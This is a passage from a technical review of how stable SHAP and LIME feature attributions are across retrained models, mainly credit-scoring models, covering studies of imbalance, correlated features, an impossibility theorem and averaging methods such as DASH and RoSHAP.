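Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with 5 models and going on to 10 or 25 only if some pairs remain uncertain. They estimate that this would take 11.75 models on average instead of 25. However, the procedure stops at the first step if a check of how often one model's trees split on each feature finds no problem. On the breast cancer data, this check found only 27% of the unstable pairs. They acknowledge that testing again after each batch also raises the chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker solve the same problem for explainer noise with a sequential test whose error rate remains valid however often one checks.

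*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, from October 2026, offers a way to avoid retraining. It keeps the structure of each tree and changes only the predictions in its leaves. If 20 of the 60 training rows in a leaf belong to the target class, the leaf predicts 20/60. One extra row with an unknown outcome would make that 20/61 or 21/61. The method distributes a small number of these imaginary rows among the leaves to make a feature's SHAP value as low as possible, then as high as possible. SHAP values are weighted sums of the leaf predictions, so a simple algorithm can find both extremes for a single tree.

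To validate the intervals, the paper retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples and recorded the range of each SHAP value. For every test instance, it calculated the Spearman correlation between the features' interval widths and their bootstrap ranges. With two imaginary rows, the average correlation ranged across four datasets from 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees and from 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests.

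These correlations show that the method can often identify which features of an instance vary most, especially in forests. They do not show that the intervals are wide enough, because the Spearman correlation would be the same if every interval were a tenth as wide. Part of the agreement may also be trivial, since a feature with a large attribution can vary more by either measure. The paper does not report how well the size of the attribution alone would predict the bootstrap range.

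The fixed structure is a more serious limitation for correlated features. If a tree splits on the debt ratio and never on income, income has a SHAP value of zero and an interval of zero width. A retrained tree may split on income instead, which can give an applicant a new main reason for refusal. The intervals may help decide which features to examine first, but measuring how often the reasons change still requires retraining.

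## What retraining experiments have found

Most experiments that retrain models and compare their explanations use credit data. *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* (Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan, 2024) was the first study to test whether explanations become less stable when defaulters are rare. Chen and colleagues took UK residential mortgages from 2016 to 2020 and lowered the share of defaulters step by step. Both SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable as the share fell, and the results were similar on two public credit datasets. According to Ballegeer and colleagues, the models were random forests and XGBoost, and the stability measures included the coefficient of variation (CoV) and sequential rank agreement (SRA).

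### Rare defaulters and expensive mistakes

Ballegeer and colleagues extended the test to logistic regression and neural networks, and to cost-sensitive versions of all four model types. An ordinary model treats every default alike during training. A cost-sensitive model counts a loss of 75% of the loan amount for accepting a defaulter, and roughly the lost profit for refusing a good borrower. For an applicant with loan amount $A_i$, predicted risk $s_i$ and refusal cost $c_i$, the expected cost is

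$$y_i\,(1-s_i)\,0.75A_i + (1-y_i)\,s_i\,c_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise. Three of the cost-sensitive models minimize the average of this cost. The random forest instead uses costs to choose where its trees split.

The cost-sensitive models had higher CoVs than the ordinary ones for both SHAP and LIME, on all four datasets and at every default rate from 1% to 30%. The CoV also rose as defaulters became rarer, most sharply at 1% and 3%.

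The results for rankings were less uniform. On the VUB and South German Credit datasets, the SRA of SHAP did not rise steadily as the default rate fell. LIME's rankings were less stable for cost-sensitive models at every default rate on three datasets, but not on South German Credit. The exception for the CoV was Give Me Some Credit, where 6.74% of borrowers default. Its CoV rose again when the training data contained at least 25% defaulters.

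The plotted results average over the four model types, so one type could be responsible for much of the difference. The accuracy figures, which come from a separate experiment at the natural default rates, show how much the types differ:

| Model type | AUC, ordinary / cost-sensitive | Brier score, ordinary / cost-sensitive | Savings, ordinary / cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.837 / 0.803 | 0.102 / 0.202 | 0.475 / 0.491 |
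| Logistic regression | 0.783 / 0.750 | 0.117 / 0.259 | 0.343 / 0.431 |
| Random forest | 0.821 / 0.825 | 0.115 / 0.117 | 0.449 / 0.438 |
| Neural network | 0.834 / 0.794 | 0.100 / 0.258 | 0.469 / 0.425 |

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the predicted risks. Predicting the average default rate for every applicant gives a score of 0.143, and three of the cost-sensitive models score worse than that. These three also have lower AUCs than their ordinary versions. Some of their instability may therefore come from lower accuracy or distorted risk levels rather than from the costs themselves. The random forest offers the fairest comparison, because its two versions are about equally accurate. If its cost-sensitive version were just as stable as the ordinary one, that would suggest that accuracy or risk levels cause the instability in the other three.

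The financial gain from accepting less stable explanations depends on the measure. The eight models did not differ significantly in savings (p = 0.125), which are the share of costs a model avoids compared with accepting everyone or refusing everyone, whichever is cheaper. The gain was large when measured by average expected cost, which three of the cost-sensitive models minimize directly. Compared with predicting the average default rate for everyone, cost-sensitive XGBoost cut this cost by 55% and ordinary XGBoost cut it by 29%.

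### Too few defaulters or tangled costs

Ballegeer and colleagues suggest two causes of instability. Models trained on few defaulters have too little data to learn stable relationships. Cost-sensitive models also mix the effect of a feature with the costs of the borrowers who have it, which makes the relationship between features and default noisier.

The number of defaulters, which falls 30-fold between the 30% and 1% samples, can account for much of the first pattern. If the spread of an attribution depended only on that number, it would grow with the inverse of its square root:

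| Default rate | Defaulters in a Home Equity sample | Expected spread, relative to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,129 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 753 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 376 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 188 | 2.4 |
| 3% | 113 | 3.2 |
| 1% | 38 | 5.5 |

The step from 3% to 1% adds more spread than all the earlier steps together. The shrinking number of defaulters should therefore cause a sharp rise at the lowest rates, even without any special effect below 5%. Training samples also overlap much more at high default rates, which would make the rise steeper still.

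A shortage of defaulters cannot explain the exception on Give Me Some Credit. Raising their share from 10% to 25% increases their number from 2,530 to 6,325 and removes only a sixth of the other borrowers, which should make the explanations more stable. Tuning may have chosen more complex models at those rates, or the extra defaulters may have changed SHAP's background data.

The scarcity of defaulters also doesn't predict the uneven SRA on South German Credit, where a sample with a 1% default rate has only seven defaulters. But rankings that are already close to random cannot get much worse. With so few defaulters, tuning may also select models that ignore most features. Those features then tie at zero importance, which can make the rankings look more stable than they are.

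The gap between ordinary and cost-sensitive models needs a different explanation, because both train on the same number of defaulters. However, it does not require costs and features to become entangled. Unequal weights alone reduce the amount of information in a sample. If borrower $i$ has weight $w_i$, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

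borrowers. Suppose one of the 38 defaulters has a loan ten times as large as each of the others. The effective number is then $47^2/137 = 16$, and the spread is about 1.5 times as large as with equal weights. In three of the four datasets, a few defaulters do have far higher costs than the rest.

Shuffling the costs among the defaulters before training would distinguish between the two possible causes. The weights would be as uneven as before but no longer related to the features. If the explanations stayed just as unstable, the uneven weights would be the cause.

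Ballegeer and colleagues also conclude that imbalance harms cost-sensitive models more than ordinary ones, because the CoVs of cost-sensitive models rise more steeply. But they would also rise more steeply if imbalance had the same proportional effect on both. Suppose costs multiply the spread by 1.5 at every default rate. Using the table above, the spreads for ordinary and cost-sensitive models would then be 1.0 and 1.5 at a 30% default rate, and 5.5 and 8.2 at 1%. The gap grows about fivefold, although the ratio stays the same.

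### One hundred credit-card models

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, changed the random seed instead of the default rate. They trained 100 XGBoost models to predict which of 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card holders would default the following month. About 22% did. The seed affected the models because each tree was trained on a random 80% of the columns and the models also sampled rows. It is unclear whether the training set also changed with the seed. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs from 0.774 to 0.781.

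One-hot encoding turned the 23 features into 79 columns, which Lin and Wang ranked by global SHAP importance in each model:

| Column | Rank in the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Payment two months late, September | 1st in 4, 2nd in 93, 3rd in 3 |
| Amount of September bill | 3rd to 5th |
| Amount paid, September | 3rd to 7th |
| Amount paid, August | 4th to 9th |
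| Use of revolving credit, August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Payment eight months late, April | 79th in all 100 |

Kendall's W over all 79 columns was 0.98. With 100 runs, W almost equals the mean Spearman correlation, so a W of 0.98 implies that a column's rank typically differed from its average by about 3.4 places. The journal version of *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* reports a W of 0.93 for the five most important columns and 0.34 for six columns of medium importance.

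The middle of the ranking is probably more stable than the 0.34 suggests. In the earlier version, Lin and Wang singled out the six columns that took the largest number of different ranks, and the 0.34 is presumably for the same six. Columns chosen at random from the middle would give a fairer comparison with the top five.

The stability at the bottom of the ranking may have little to do with the model. The five lowest-ranked columns each apply to between 2 and 58 of the 30,000 accounts, so many trees will never split on them. Ties at zero may therefore keep them in the same places, which also raises the overall W. Adding up the columns of each original feature would avoid most of these ties and show whether repayment status in August is itself unstable, or only its division into categories.

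### Twenty rounds of freight data

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* used 5,964 past deliveries of medicines and other health supplies to train and test models that predicted whether a delivery went by air or by truck and ship. Each of the study's 20 seeds changed the model, the 80% of deliveries used for training, and the sample of 100 test shipments to explain.

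Over 100 runs, the random forest and gradient boosting had mean accuracies of 86.8% and 86.7%. Logistic regression reached 84.3%, and three neural networks ranged from 83.3% to 85.0%. Always predicting air would have been right 75.8% of the time. The smallest network, with two hidden neurons, was the least accurate and had the least consistent top five features. Its accuracy also varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 for the others. The paper attributes this variation to occasional training failures. Some of the network's unstable explanations may come from those failed runs.

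Changing which shipments were explained probably made the lower ranks noisier too. Of the 47 features, 38 are destination countries, and 14 of those countries have fewer than 20 shipments in the whole dataset. A random sample of 100 shipments will usually contain none of them, so such a country's importance depends partly on which shipments are sampled.

### When the data shift

Meyer and colleagues had already studied retraining in 2023, with a focus on training data that change over time. They derived a limit on how far the weights of a neural network can move when its data change:

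$$\|\theta_2 - \theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights before and after retraining, $d$ is the distance between the two datasets, and $L$ measures how sensitive the first model is to its inputs. $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and $C$ is a constant expected to be small. A second result links the change in weights to the change in gradients, which show how the prediction responds to each feature. Together, the two results suggest that stronger weight decay and smoother activation functions make explanations more stable. The proof assumes that training continues from the old weights and reaches a minimum, so it gives a reason to expect the effect in ordinary retraining but doesn't guarantee it.

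Meyer and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median, first on data from before 2012 and then on all years. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.01 cut the average change in gradients from 0.295 to 0.003, while test accuracy stayed between 92.5% and 93.9%. Ranked explanations improved much less, with sign agreement among the top features rising from 0.52 to 0.67 for SHAP and from 0.59 to 0.70 for LIME. Weight decay makes the gradients smaller, so the differences between them can shrink a hundredfold even when the order of the features still changes.

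Lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer passes through the data also made gradients more stable. However, all the retrained networks started from the same initial weights, so the experiment leaves out an important source of variation. It also uses random noise as a simple stand-in for real changes in borrowers.

Later work has examined explanations of cases that differ from the training data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict goal difference from counts of events such as shots and tackles, using 5,396 matches from Europe's top five leagues. They trained each model with five seeds and compared the resulting global SHAP rankings, first for matches from the same leagues and then for 17 matches of a Taiwanese university team.

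| Model | Mean error (goals) | Rank correlation, elite matches | Rank correlation, university matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.20 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Neural network | 1.18 | 0.909 | 0.231 |

The random forest and the neural network were about equally accurate on elite matches, and both had stable explanations there. On university matches, the feature rankings from neural networks trained with different seeds were almost unrelated to each other. A likely reason is that a random forest's predictions level off outside the range of its training data, whereas networks trained with different seeds can extrapolate in different directions. Tsai and colleagues instead see the instability as a sign that university football has no settled hierarchy of important features. But the models never trained on university matches, and the random forest's explanations were stable on them, so the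 instability is better evidence of how the networks extrapolate than of how university football works.

The result suggests that it would help lenders to explain predictions for some unusual applicants as well as for a representative test set. It is a reason for caution, but 17 matches from one team are too few to estimate how large the effect usually is.

### Which models are more stable

The studies changed different things between runs and compared different kinds of explanation, which limits what one can conclude from their figures:

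| Study | What changed between runs | Explanations compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ballegeer and colleagues | Training rows, at eight default rates | Individual |
| Lin and Wang | Random seed | Global |
| *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* | Seed, training rows and explained rows | Global |
| Meyer and colleagues | Noise in the training data, or added years | Individual |
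| Tsai and colleagues | Random seed | Global |

The mean rank correlation was 0.98 for boosted trees in the credit-card study and about 0.76 in the freight study. The new training rows in the freight study explain at most part of this gap, because the credit-card models had about five times as much training data, their explainer was designed for trees and so had no noise from sampling feature subsets, and ties at the bottom of the rankings probably raised their correlation.

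Comparisons between models are more reliable within a single study than across studies. Neural networks were less stable than tree ensembles in the football study, and the smallest network was less stable than the tree ensembles in the freight study. Caraker and colleagues also found neural networks less stable in their breast cancer experiments, with 87% of feature pairs unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Averaging many trees probably helps, since Meyer and colleagues found that random forests had much more stable explanations than single decision trees.

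Neither tree ensembles nor logistic regression has clearly more stable explanations. In the freight study, logistic regression had the more stable full ranking of features, but the tree ensembles had the more stable top five. An experiment that changes only the seed cannot determine which is more stable. In the football study, for example, XGBoost's error was identical to three decimal places for all five seeds, so its explanations may not have changed at all.

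### SHAP or LIME

Ballegeer and colleagues generally found lower coefficients of variation (CoVs) for LIME than for SHAP, although LIME explanations are noisier than SHAP explanations when repeated on the same model. Both can be true because SHAP attributions close to zero have high CoVs.

Suppose the debt ratio has an average weight of 9 points, with a standard deviation of 1 across retrained models, and LIME's sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. LIME's CoV is $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}/9 = 0.12$. For an applicant whose debt ratio is 0.1 standard deviations above average, the SHAP attribution averages only 0.9 points. If the average of the background data varies by 0.02 between runs, the attribution has a standard deviation of about 0.21 and a CoV of 0.23. SHAP's CoV is nearly twice LIME's, even though SHAP has no sampling noise in this example and its attribution varies much less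 in absolute terms.

Measures of the top features avoid this problem. Meyer and colleagues report the following results for the top three features on three datasets:

| Dataset | Sign agreement, SHAP / LIME | Consistent direction, SHAP / LIME | Same features and signs, SHAP / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.58 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.35 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| Loans | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.91 / 0.45 | 0.19 / 0.18 |
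| Income | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.86 |

LIME kept the same features in the top three about as well as SHAP, or better. SHAP was better at keeping the direction of every feature that appeared in either top three, by a wide margin on two datasets. The life-expectancy figures vary a lot between trials, and the income data have only six features. For XGBoost models on the loan data, Meyer and colleagues found SHAP more stable overall, but they describe their results for trees as preliminary.

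So neither method is more stable in general. A lender that tells applicants whether a feature counted for or against them has some reason to prefer SHAP. The evidence for LIME is strongest when it only matters which features rank at the top, and it would be more convincing if the study had also measured how much LIME's explanations varied across repeated runs on each model.

### Similar accuracy, different explanations

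Similar accuracy does not guarantee similar explanations. In the credit-card study, the AUC varied by less than 0.01 between models, while the rank of one column varied by 46 places. The top two columns hardly moved, though, so the effect varied across the ranking. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* also concludes, from synthetic and real credit data, that predictive performance alone is not enough to judge a model's reliability.

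Explanations differ more between types of model. In the freight study, some pairs of models had the same top five features, but the mean Jaccard similarity was only 0.44. Logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination and type of product, while the tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on the four numerical features. The random forest was significantly more accurate than every linear and neural model, so some of the disagreement may reflect patterns that the weaker models missed.

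The disagreement does not seem to come mainly from errors in SHAP, since both SHAP and LIME picked out features that the models used. When the freight study replaced each model's top five SHAP features with their training averages, the predicted probability changed by 18.3 percentage points on average. Replacing LIME's top five changed it by 16.3 points, and replacing five random features changed it by 4.7 points.

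Models that differ in global feature importance can still give similar results for a particular case. The freight study compared all six trained models on one air shipment of rapid test kits to Nigeria. All six predicted air with near certainty, and the destination had the largest positive SHAP contribution in every model.

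## Correlated features, near-ties and averaging over models

Much of the disagreement between equally accurate models comes from correlated features. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either and predict about equally well. Small chance differences in training then determine which one ranks higher.

### How correlation makes an order flip

The debt ratio and income from the opening section show the arithmetic. To keep the signs simple, replace income with the shortfall below average income, so that the two features have a correlation of $\rho = +0.85$ and both weights are positive. Moving $\delta$ points of weight from one feature to the other adds

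$$2\delta^2(1-\rho)$$

to the mean squared error. For 2 points, that is 1.2. Raising both weights by 2 points instead adds $2\delta^2(1+\rho)$, or 14.8. The data therefore determine the sum of the weights much better than the difference between them.

For a linear regression on $n$ rows, Caraker and colleagues give the variance of that difference as $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of outcomes around the predictions. Suppose the lender has 1,000 past loans and $\sigma$ is 40 percentage points, which is about right when 20% of borrowers default. The last three columns give the flip rate for three pairs of true weights.

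| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Weights 7 and 7 | Weights 8 and 6 | Weights 12 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 50% | 13% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 4.6 | 50% | 33% | 2% |
| 0.98 | 12.6 | 50% | 44% | 21% |

Correlated features swap ranks often only if they are also similarly important. More data helps with a near-tie. With 100,000 loans, the 33% in the middle row falls to almost zero. If two features are exactly tied, either order remains equally likely however many loans there are, although the gap between them shrinks towards zero.

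Real data show the same pattern. In the breast cancer data, worst perimeter and worst area have a correlation of 0.98 and average importances of 0.94 and 0.90. Their flip rate across 50 XGBoost models was 48%. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but unequal importance, and their order flipped in only 2% of models. In data from the lender Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86. Age was about three times as important as credit history length, and their order never changed.

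It is less clear how large the difference in importance between two features has to be to keep their ranking from flipping. Caraker and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2. They report a flip rate of 48% for this case in one table and 0% in another.

### The impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues also prove that no ranking can have all three of these properties when models disagree about the order of two features:

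- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model gives it a larger attribution.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model.
- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, without ties.

The premise, called the Rashomon property, is that one model gives feature $j$ a larger attribution than feature $k$, while another model does the opposite. The name comes from statisticians' term for the existence of many different, equally good models.

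To prove this, suppose a ranking had all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts one of the two features first, say the debt ratio. Because it is stable, it also puts the debt ratio first for model B. But income has the larger attribution in model B, so a faithful ranking would have to put income first, which is a contradiction.

Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof needs no axioms beyond the Rashomon property and uses nothing specific to SHAP, trees or correlation. The Rashomon property does not involve accuracy either, but accuracy matters in practice because the lender could discard a clearly worse model and keep the other's ranking.

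Caraker and colleagues show that the premise holds under symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions exchanged. Real features are rarely that symmetric. The paper's subtitle rules out such a ranking "under collinearity", but the Lending Club features show that this is too broad for the models that training actually produces. The theorem also doesn't distinguish a pair whose order flips once in a thousand runs from one whose order flips in half of them.

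The quantitative results need more assumptions, up to 16 axioms in all. One concerns gradient boosting, in which each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree splits on the debt ratio, it captures much of the information that the debt ratio shares with income, so later trees gain less from splitting on income. For two features with correlation $\rho$, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured one gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the attribution of the other, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9.

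In their simulations at that correlation, the favoured feature had only 2.0 times as many splits with single-split trees, 1.3 times as many at depth 3 and 1.9 times as many at depth 6. The derivation also assumes that a feature's attribution is proportional to its number of splits. On the breast cancer data, the ratio of attribution to splits had a CoV across models of 0.35 for single-split trees and 0.66 for depth 6. The Lean proof shows that the formula follows from the axioms, but it cannot show that XGBoost satisfies them. Caraker and colleagues describe the quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

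### A defect, or accurate news about the models

A flip is a problem for anyone who wants to know what drives default, or who acts on the reasons for a refusal, even though SHAP may be describing each model correctly. Bensmail (2026) argues in *EvoXplain* that such differences should be reported as a finding rather than averaged away as noise.

An example from the breast cancer data supports this view. Bensmail compared two logistic regressions that had different explanations but similar accuracy, about 95%. For one malignant tumour, one model gave a 72% probability of cancer and the other gave 4%. The different explanations reflected a real difference between the models, which a method that gave both the same explanation would have hidden.

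Explanations can also differ between models that make the same predictions. Suppose one model uses annual salary and another uses monthly salary. They make the same prediction for every real person, but SHAP gives all the credit to annual salary in one model and to monthly salary in the other. This happens because SHAP combines one person's annual salary with another person's monthly salary, which creates rows that could not exist. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proves that explanations of this kind can be unstable even when models agree on real data.

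Conditional SHAP avoids the impossible rows. It fills in an unknown feature with values typical of people who share the known feature values, so both salary models get the same explanation, with half the credit for each feature. But a feature can get credit even if the model ignores it, and the typical values are hard to estimate when there are many features.

Conditional SHAP makes the values more stable, but the ranking can still change. If the features in the opening example are normally distributed, the first applicant's conditional attributions are 7.3 for the debt ratio and 6.7 for income in model A, and the reverse in model B. Ordinary SHAP gave 9 and 5. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 0.6, but the order still flips. This agrees with Caraker and colleagues, who prove that the impossibility also applies to conditional SHAP when two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles.

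Comparing the models' predictions as well as their explanations helps to distinguish these cases. If two models give an applicant different reasons and different risk estimates, the lender has a problem with its models. If the risk estimates agree for this applicant and similar ones, the change in reasons mostly reflects how importance is divided between overlapping features.

### A constant explanation is perfectly stable

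A program that ignores the model can get a perfect score on the stability metrics. If it always gives five features 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in alphabetical order, the CoV, the sequential rank agreement and every flip rate are 0, and Kendall's W and the top-k overlap are 1. Checking the explanation against the model exposes the problem. In the freight study, for example, replacing a model's top five features with their averages changed its predictions far more than replacing five random features. The alphabetical list would usually fail that test.

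Caraker and colleagues mention a less obvious example, which is to report the average attribution over all possible models as the explanation for each one. This is also stable by construction, so a low flip rate cannot show that an averaged explanation is correct for any particular model. The repeatable explanations from K-Means backgrounds had the same weakness.

### Averaging over models

Averaging is nevertheless the remedy that Caraker and colleagues recommend. Their method, DASH, averages each feature's global importance over many independently trained models. Their summary promises a flip rate below 1% with at least 25 models, but most of the results they report are higher:

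| Data | Flip rate, one model | Flip rate, average of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated correlated features | 16% to 19% | 3% to 4% |
| German Credit, job and telephone | 40% | 0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards, average of correlated pairs | not given | 4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards, bills in months 5 and 6 | not given | 16% |
| Breast cancer, worst perimeter and worst area | 45% | 30% |

The breast cancer rate had to fall to zero for averages of 50 models, because there were only 50 models. With a gap of 0.15 standard deviations between the two features, an average of 25 independent models would get the order wrong 23% of the time, and reducing this to 1% would take about 240 models. Averaging 25 models reduces the error rate to 1% only if the gap is at least 0.47 standard deviations, and about half of the correlated pairs examined had gaps below 0.5.

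Their simulation of loan refusals, described in the opening section, has a similar problem. They report that averaging made the top reason stable for everyone, but they describe training only 25 models. That is enough for just one average of 25, with no second average to compare it to.

When two features are exactly tied, averaging does not lower the flip rate, because the gap between their averages shrinks but its sign is still random. Caraker and colleagues prove an exact tie only for balanced ensembles, in which each feature dominates in the same number of models. In practice, an analyst has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie.

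Averaging itself is also open to objection, because the average may not explain the model that made the decision. If model A refuses the first applicant, the debt ratio contributed 9 points and income 5. The average over models A and B gives each feature 7 points, which is wrong for both features. Caraker and colleagues stress that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, but the decision and its explanation then come from different models. For explaining or debugging one deployed model, they suggest reporting its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about instability.

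The lender could answer this objection by deploying the average model. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) points out that the average of several models' SHAP values is exactly the SHAP explanation of a model that averages their predictions. In the example, that model is $20 + 7D - 7I + 4M$, and 7 points each is its correct explanation. The average model may also predict better. In a simulated regression, Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks with test errors between 0.47 and 0.62, and averaging their predictions gave an error of 0.42.

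If a lender uses the average prediction of 25 models, averaging their signed SHAP values explains that prediction, provided that all the models share the same background data and the lender averages predictions on the scale that SHAP explains. The same is true of the ridge version of LIME if every model is explained with the same altered copies of the input. It is not true of DASH, because DASH averages absolute values. If income contributes +8 points in one model and −8 in another, DASH reports 8, but the contribution in the average of the two models is 0. Using the average prediction also requires the lender to run and maintain 25 models instead of one.

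### Reporting the whole distribution

Xiang and colleagues' method, RoSHAP, estimates the distribution of each feature's total attribution, which keeps more information than an average. They train a model on each bootstrap sample and explain the rows left out of that sample. In their simulation, which had 10 informative features among 1,000, a single SHAP run gave the most informative feature an attribution of zero and ranked it 669th. RoSHAP ranked it second with 10 runs and first with 1,000. In both cases, eight of the ten informative features were in the top 12, but the lowest-ranked one came 317th with 10 runs and 85th with 1,000.

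Xiang and colleagues justify using only a few runs by proving that a feature's total attribution is approximately normally distributed. The proof assumes that the attributions of different rows vary independently. In a retraining experiment, however, one model explains all the rows in a run, so their attributions tend to rise and fall together. The plotted distributions in the simulation look roughly normal, apart from the zeros. But on a gene dataset with 72 patients, they found that a few patients dominated the variance and the approximation failed.

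Their simulation did not include near-duplicate features, which the RoSHAP score can rank too low. Suppose each model uses either income or salary, so that each feature has a total attribution of 10 in half of the runs and 0 in the rest. By the formula given earlier, each scores $0.5 \times 10^2/5 = 10$. A separate feature with a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 25, so it ranks above both, even though income and salary together contribute 10 in every run.

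*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) goes further by considering the Rashomon set for each bootstrap sample, which contains every model whose error is below a chosen limit. The size of this set and the range of importances within it can change a lot between samples, so the method combines importances over both models and samples. It reports a distribution from which one can read an average or an interquartile range. This covers good models that a single training run per sample would miss, but it requires finding those models and choosing the error limit.

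### Ties, groups and partial orders

Another option is to give up completeness by leaving some pairs of features unranked. Caraker and colleagues tested a version of SHAP that ranks two features only if their confidence intervals do not overlap. In simulations, its flip rate was 0.2% to 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of 40 pairs. For a refused applicant, they suggest naming income and the debt ratio jointly as the main risk factors.

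Miroshnikov and colleagues attribute predictions to groups of dependent features. This also helps with dilution, where many overlapping features share the credit and each one looks unimportant. The simplest method adds up the attributions within each group. In the opening example, the debt ratio and income together contribute 14 points to the first applicant's risk in both models, so the flip disappears.

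One can also treat each group as a single player in the Shapley calculation. With 20 features in five groups, this requires 32 combinations instead of more than a million. Miroshnikov and colleagues form the groups with a measure of dependence that can detect non-linear relationships, which an ordinary correlation may miss. They prove that if the groups are independent of one another, ordinary and conditional SHAP give the same group explanations, so two models that agree on real data get the same explanation.

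Grouping does not help with every applicant. Suppose someone is one standard deviation above average in both debt ratio and income, which is unusual. The two features together add $9 - 5 = 4$ points of risk in model A and remove 4 in model B. The models disagree about this applicant's risk by 8 points, so the unstable explanation accurately reflects a difference between them. Grouping by correlation alone can also discard a reliable distinction, such as age being more important than credit history in the Lending Club data.

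Laberge and colleagues keep an order between two features only if it holds in every model in the Rashomon set. This gives a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking. Their example uses the five neural networks mentioned above. The first two of the four features had a correlation of 0.75 and played symmetric roles in the true function, so neither should rank higher. But the average SHAP values were 3.90 for the first and 4.65 for the second, and four of the five networks ranked the second higher. The one that did not had the second-lowest error.

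The partial order does not rank those two features against each other, but it places both above the two minor features. Variance alone would make them look untrustworthy, because theirs was higher than that of the minor features, even though they always ranked above them. Laberge and colleagues also prove that any order they keep agrees with the order by average attribution and by average rank.

The result depends on how much error the analyst allows, because a looser limit admits more models that can disagree. Laberge and colleagues can check the whole Rashomon set for linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For other models, the analyst usually has to sample, so the result also depends on the number of runs. If two features have a flip rate of 5%, five independent runs have a 77% chance of all agreeing with the usual order, but 25 runs have only a 28% chance.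 A rule that requires agreement in a set share of runs, such as 95%, depends less on the number of runs, but it no longer guarantees that all good models agree.

### When explanations form clusters

An average can also mislead if the runs fall into separate clusters. Bensmail trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of ten splits of the breast cancer data, varying the regularization parameter $C$ (a higher $C$ means a weaker penalty on large weights). The explanations formed two clusters on every split, and the models in both had similar accuracy. On one split, the clusters contained 663 and 337 models, and the average explanation lay in the sparse region between them. Bensmail calls such an average a "ghost explanation" because it may not match any trained model.

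However, the method could have created these clusters. Before clustering, Bensmail subtracts the average explanation from each run's explanation and rescales the result to length 1. If the explanations were spread evenly along a straight line, subtracting the average would put half of them on each side of zero. Rescaling would then move each one to exactly −1 or +1, producing two perfect clusters from an even spread. The real explanations lay along a smooth arc, so the method may have split them in a similar way.

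Two other results support this doubt. All the explanations fell into one cluster when $C$ was fixed, and several clusters appeared when $C$ was varied, even in simulated data with uncorrelated features. The experiment therefore mainly reflects the choice of $C$, not correlation or ordinary retraining.

On every split, the recorded values of $C$ in both clusters covered almost the full range, usually with similar averages. Bensmail takes this as evidence that models with the same settings can work in different ways. But the training data were fixed and the solver was deterministic, so the same $C$ should always give the same model. Either something else varied between runs or some values of $C$ were matched to the wrong models. Random forests also showed two partly overlapping regions, but their hyperparameters may have varied too.

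Real clusters can still occur. With an L1 penalty, for example, two correlated features may have attributions of 10 and 0 in half the runs and 0 and 10 in the other half. The average is 5 and 5, which describes none of the models. Each feature has a CoV of about 1, but a smooth spread of attributions could have the same CoV. Plotting one feature's original attributions against the other's, with one point per run, would show the two clusters. The analyst could then report both explanations and the share of runs that produced each.
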